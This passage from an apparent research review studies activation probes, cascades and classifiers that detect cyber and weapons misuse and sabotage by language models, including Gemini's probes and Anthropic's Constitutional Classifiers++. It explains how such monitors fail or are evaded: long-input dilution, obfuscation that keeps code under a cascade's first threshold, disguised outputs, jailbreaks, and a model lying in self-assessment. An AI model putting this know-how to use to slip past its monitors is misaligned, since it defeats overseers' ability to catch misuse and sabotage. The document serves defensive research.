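Information can also affect a model's behaviour without affecting a probe that seems to measure it. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose developers deliberately gave it a harmless hidden behaviour. When an English text ends with a certain Latin phrase, the model continues in French. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French sentences from English ones, and every probe recognised ordinary French.

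After the Latin phrase, the probes classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end. Corrupting the activations at the last token in any layer prevented the switch to French, so the signal that caused it was present throughout. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model carries this signal in a direction at right angles to the one that separates ordinary French from English. They say the evidence only hints at this, partly because the ordinary French direction is poorly defined in those layers.

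The probes may have been right, since the text up to that point contained no French, and an instruction to switch to French later is different from French text. A sabotage monitor could similarly miss a plan to write harmful code if its training examples all show the code itself and the model represents the plan differently. In the example with two numbers, the plan would be represented by a third number, to which the probe gives no weight.

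*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether probes generalise better when built from sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to correspond to recognisable concepts. On eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance through translation into another language or altered names, these probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

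One feature shows why. An automatic description labelled it as a feature for mentions of living rooms, but it responded mainly to the English words and not at all to the French ones. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 after translation into French. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing seemingly irrelevant features, which slightly improved two of the three probes they tested. Vasson and colleagues found a related weakness in code. When they replaced the activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the probes became 4 to 12 points worse at ranking original programs above versions in which the variable had lost its role. Sparse autoencoders may improve, but a feature's label is not good evidence that the feature ignores form.

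### A fragile probe or a different input

A changed verdict does not always mean that the probe is fragile. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes on three models. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri changed only how many inputs the computer processed at once and how precisely it stored numbers, which slightly alters the rounding of every activation.

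When the probes read the prompt, which was the same in both runs, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. When they read the twentieth generated token, 2.8% changed. But rounding can also change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the text then continues differently. Khatri therefore separated comparisons where the generated tokens matched at every position checked from those where they differed. Verdicts changed in 0.15% of the matching cases and 12.9% of the differing ones. The differing cases made up about a fifth of the comparisons but accounted for roughly 96% of the changed verdicts.

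The probes were also about equally accurate on both versions of the text, so most of the changed verdicts were not a sign of failure. Overall accuracy moved by only 0.31 points while 2.8% of individual verdicts changed, so nearly all of the changes were invisible in the overall figure. Both tasks were easy, though, and a monitor with a strict threshold on harder material would have more cases close to the boundary.

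The typing-error study lies between these two situations. The errors changed the text, but the model nearly always understood the request the same way, so most of the lost recall reflects a weakness of the probe. With obfuscated code, the cause of a miss would often be less clear, because the reviewer may also have misunderstood what the program does, and a better probe would not fix that.

When the model writes obfuscated code itself, even a good probe is likely to score it differently from plain code, but the difference matters only if the score falls below the threshold.

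### How far the results extend to obfuscated code

The indirect evidence on renaming is fairly good. Vasson and colleagues measured small losses, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiment a coding model learned to evade a word-counting detector but not a probe. New names alone are therefore unlikely to defeat a well-trained probe on a capable model. These results don't give an expected recall, because the code studies report rankings, AUROC or accuracy on balanced sets, and the typing errors lowered recall far more than AUROC.

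Models handle restructured code less well than code with renamed variables. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), six open models predicted programs' outputs at least as well after variables were renamed as before, but the best model's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 16.1% when loops were written out step by step. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that predictions mostly held up under changes that preserve a program's meaning, with some exceptions, notably among frontier models. A probe's results on renamed variables are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on restructured programs.

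None of these experiments tests obfuscation as heavy as packing or virtualization. A message with typing errors and a program with renamed identifiers are both still readable. If the reviewing model cannot read a program at all, the stability of its activations under small changes hardly matters.

It is also hard to predict whether a change in surface form will cause missed attacks or false alarms. Typing errors mainly caused missed attacks, but obfuscation mainly caused false alarms on harmless scripts in the classifiers that Ren and colleagues built on the representations of three older code models. None of the studies in this section measured how often a malicious-code probe flags harmless obfuscated programs.

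The result from Fang and Marks is the most relevant to a model that writes disguised code from the start, but ROT-13 keeps the words in order. A model writing a restructured program has to keep track of how scattered pieces work together, and it may represent their joint purpose only at a few points in the text or while planning.

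## Probes in use against cyber misuse

Google DeepMind runs activation probes on the public versions of Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. The probes that Kramár and colleagues describe check users' requests, not the code that Gemini writes in response, so they provide only indirect evidence about disguised code. But they are among the best-documented activation monitors in use, and a monitor for code would share some of their problems, such as harmful material that makes up a tiny part of a very long input or closely resembles legitimate security work.

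The published figures come from test sets. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now in use, but they do not report how well those probes perform on live traffic.

### Short attacks in long inputs

A request to Gemini can include entire code repositories. The long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the attack requests used in training had fewer than 10,000. The longer the input, the more completely averaging hides a short harmful passage. If m harmful tokens in an input of n tokens each score a, and the others each score b, the mean is

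b + (m/n)(a − b)

Suppose that harmful tokens score +5 and all others −1. A harmful passage of 100 tokens in a 1,000-token request raises the mean score from −1 to −0.4. In a 900,000-token request, it raises the mean only to −0.9993, a change far too small to notice among the differences between harmless inputs.

An attention probe is meant to help by giving suspicious tokens more weight. If y_j is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it, and q and v are learned lists of weights, the score is

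Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

But the sum in the denominator still grows with every token. If each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens account for 92% of the total weight in the short request but only about 1% in the long one.

Taking a maximum avoids this dilution. The design that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax has several scoring heads, each with its own list of weights v_h, and adds up the highest token score from each head:

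Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Harmless tokens can't lower this score, but they can trigger false alarms, which become a serious problem in very long requests. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, a harmless request would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

Rolling windows are a compromise. The probe computes an attention-weighted average over each run of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. With α_j as the attention weight of token j and s_j as its score, this is

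max_t [ Σ_{j=t−9..t} α_j s_j / Σ_{j=t−9..t} α_j ]

In this design, only nearby text can dilute the signal from a harmful passage, and a stray token usually has less influence than it would under a plain maximum. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for their further experiments. The table shows how several designs performed on long inputs.

| Probe | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
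|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling windows (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The averaged linear probe flagged 0.87% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless inputs, so an alarm was only weak evidence of an attack. The attention probe raised no false alarms and missed nearly all the attacks, as the dilution argument predicts, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

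The last row shows that an attention probe can work on long inputs if it is trained on them, but this made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. Changing the pooling worked nearly as well without any long training examples. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. In both of the designs they examined, the search had arrived at something like MultiMax.

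Rolling windows are suited to code whose harmful part is concentrated in one place. They would probably be less effective on a restructured program in which no run of 10 tokens looks suspicious by itself.

### The probe and the model it reads

The selected probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues compared it with asking the model directly whether a request was an attack. Wiryadi made a similar comparison on vulnerable functions, with far smaller models.

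| Test set | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short requests about security | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Long inputs | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Conversations about security | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long inputs | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26.25% | 13.51% |
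| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Jailbreaks are ways of getting a model to help despite its safeguards. For the known jailbreaks, the researchers applied published techniques to harmful requests. For the red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests to make their purpose less obvious, and another model checked that Gemini's replies were still harmful. Despite its name, this set was not adapted to the probe. An earlier version refined each attempt using feedback, but this worked no better than rewriting each request once.

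The probe did better on the known jailbreaks and much worse on the rewritten requests, possibly because many known jailbreaks leave the original request readable, so a rolling window can find it, while a rewritten request may contain no single passage that looks harmful. The same explanation would fit the gradual conversations, where the harm also becomes apparent only from the conversation as a whole. If this is right, such a probe would detect a malicious function surrounded by junk code more reliably than one that had itself been rewritten.

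Error rates also depend on the choice of threshold. An averaged probe with a moving window missed only 14.15% of the rewritten requests, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless long inputs. The researchers set each threshold to minimise a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. With a lower weight on false alarms, the selected probe would have caught more of the rewritten requests and raised more false alarms. Without an AUROC for each test set, it is hard to tell how much of the selected probe's disadvantage a lower threshold would remove.

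Some of the differences also rest on few examples. Judging from the percentages, the probe flagged 7 of 61 harmless conversations about security, and Flash flagged 12.

The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% across all the tests, compared with 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the cheaper Flash Lite. No probe in the main results had a lower error than Flash or Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write in one place that a version of their probe outperformed all the language models. They more accurately describe the performance elsewhere as comparable at a fraction of the cost, and put the probe's cost at less than a ten-thousandth of the language model's.

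### Referring uncertain requests to a language model

A false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary requests is too high for a system that blocks people automatically, especially when attacks are rare. Operators therefore combine a probe with a language model in a cascade, which uses two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats the request as an attack.
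- If the score falls between the two, a language model decides.

If the probe costs c_P per request, the language model costs c_L, and the probe refers a share d of requests, the average cost is

c_P + d·c_L

Since c_P is close to zero, the cost depends almost entirely on d. Referring about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean referring about 2% of requests if those requests were of typical length.

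Referring requests to the language model beyond the best point made the results worse, because the two make different mistakes and the language model was then overruling the probe on requests that the probe had mostly judged correctly. Using Pro as the second stage was worse than using Flash at every cost level. However, the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers chose the best settings by looking at the test results, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results.

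A cascade also has a weakness that matters for disguise. Let A be the share of attacks that score at or above the upper threshold, B the share that fall in the middle, and r the language model's recall on that middle group. The cascade's recall is

A + B·r

If A is 50%, B is 20% and r is 80%, the cascade catches 66% of attacks. A perfect language model would raise this only to 70%, because the other 30% never reach it. If obfuscation lowers the probe's score on malicious code below the first threshold, a stronger reviewer will not help, because it never sees that code. The operator can lower the threshold, but then has to run more reviews.

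### Anthropic's combined classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in the same month, describes a system that sends even the most suspicious cases to a second stage. The system guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks. Its probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout the exchange, including while the model writes its answer, so it is closer to a monitor on a model that writes code.

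Training such a probe is hard because the labels apply to entire exchanges, while the probe must score every token. A harmful answer may begin with the same words as a harmless one, so if training treated all of its tokens as harmful, the probe would learn to flag the shared opening. Anthropic's researchers therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's smoothed score at that token. Most of the training loss then comes from tokens with high scores, including confident false alarms. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, a probe trained this way on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

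The probe and the fine-tuned classifier also made less similar errors than two fine-tuned classifiers did, so combining them was worthwhile. In the final system, the second stage uses

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran the system for a month on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it act on its verdicts. The probe referred about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a language model on every exchange, and an eighth of the computation of a cascade whose first stage was a small language model.

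Adding the probe did not lower the refusal rate, which was 0.05% with the probe and 0.036% for the cascade without one. The paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first generation of these classifiers, but a later implementation of that generation refused only 0.073%.

The tests also don't clearly show that adding the probe made the system more robust. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the people hired to attack the final system found one serious weakness, and nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. Attackers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the cascade without a probe. At that rate, they would have found one or two in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is not a clear improvement. The probe's main proven benefit is that it greatly reduced the computation the system needed without making it obviously easier to beat.

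In an earlier version of the system, Anthropic's classifier read answers without the questions, and some attackers got past it with disguised answers that made little sense on their own. A classifier that read the question and answer together had less than half the rate of serious weaknesses per attempt, though this comparison rests on 13 weaknesses in one system and 2 in the other. A reviewer who receives only a finished, obfuscated program has the same problem as the older classifier, because the conversation that would explain the program is missing.

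Disguising a model's output can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack that involved disguised output and to 32.3% under another. Research presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, found that determined attackers can defeat activation monitors, with some loss of model performance on a complex coding task.

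### Performance on unfamiliar data

Probes can fail without any attacker if live requests differ from the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test and training examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on that. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. David and colleagues saw a similar drop in their study of typing errors.

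Part of the loss may occur because the test ranks scores from separately trained probes in a single list, although a score of 2 from one probe may not mean the same as a score of 2 from another. This cannot explain the whole loss, because accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points.

Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could often get the right answer by recognising the dataset. To measure this, Fomin trained probes on sparse autoencoder features and compared each feature's weight w_j with its weight w_j^(−i) after removing dataset i:

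r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

The value is near 1 if the feature mattered about equally whichever dataset was missing, and near 0 or below if its usefulness depended on one particular dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. The malware classifiers that recognised packers also relied on shortcuts, but here neither balancing the classes nor several other standard remedies removed the problem. On datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, the accuracy gap was still 12.5 points.

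At matched false positive rates, the probes still detected more attacks hidden in documents and in the results of an agent's tools than two commercially developed text classifiers and Llama itself did. Their weakness on new data is therefore no reason to assume that an output-based check would do better.

Cyber misuse is harder for probes to detect because attackers and defenders discuss the same things. An employee analysing malware after a break-in may use nearly the same words as a criminal who wants to adapt it. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on five models, using pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form, one harmful and one legitimate. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on ordinary test data, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs.

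At the thresholds chosen in advance, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The probe on Llama blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. The probes scored the harmful request above its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but this is little help to an operator who sees one request at a time. Choosing new thresholds on other matched pairs still left an average error of 23% to 33%.

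Each of these simple probes was fitted on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the harmless ones were mostly about unrelated topics, so topic alone was nearly enough to separate the two sets. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs for three of the models, these probes recovered the distinction, so the activations contained the information. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in their training data, and their selected probe flagged only 6.71% of new ones. The equivalent for a probe on code would be to train on legitimate security tools as well as malware.

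### Monitors that answer in words

Anthropic has also begun to use its models to check their own conversations for possible misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a short instruction after each response prompts Claude to assess the conversation's safety. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not account for misuse that both missed.

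Self-assessment has been in use since June 2026 and has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. It is a natural alternative to a probe for catching malicious users, since it needs no labelled activations and Zhang and colleagues expect it to improve with each new model. It is less suitable for detecting sabotage, because the model would be reporting on itself and could lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes address this problem by testing whether a model's denial of sabotage is a lie.

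A third approach translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The method needs no examples labelled "malicious", and a description could mention a plan that nobody had thought to train a probe for. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. However, training does not directly reward true descriptions, and producing one takes far more computation than a probe's weighted sum.

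Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team still considers activation monitoring increasingly urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These changes weaken monitors that depend on a model's written reasoning, but not those that read only the finished code.
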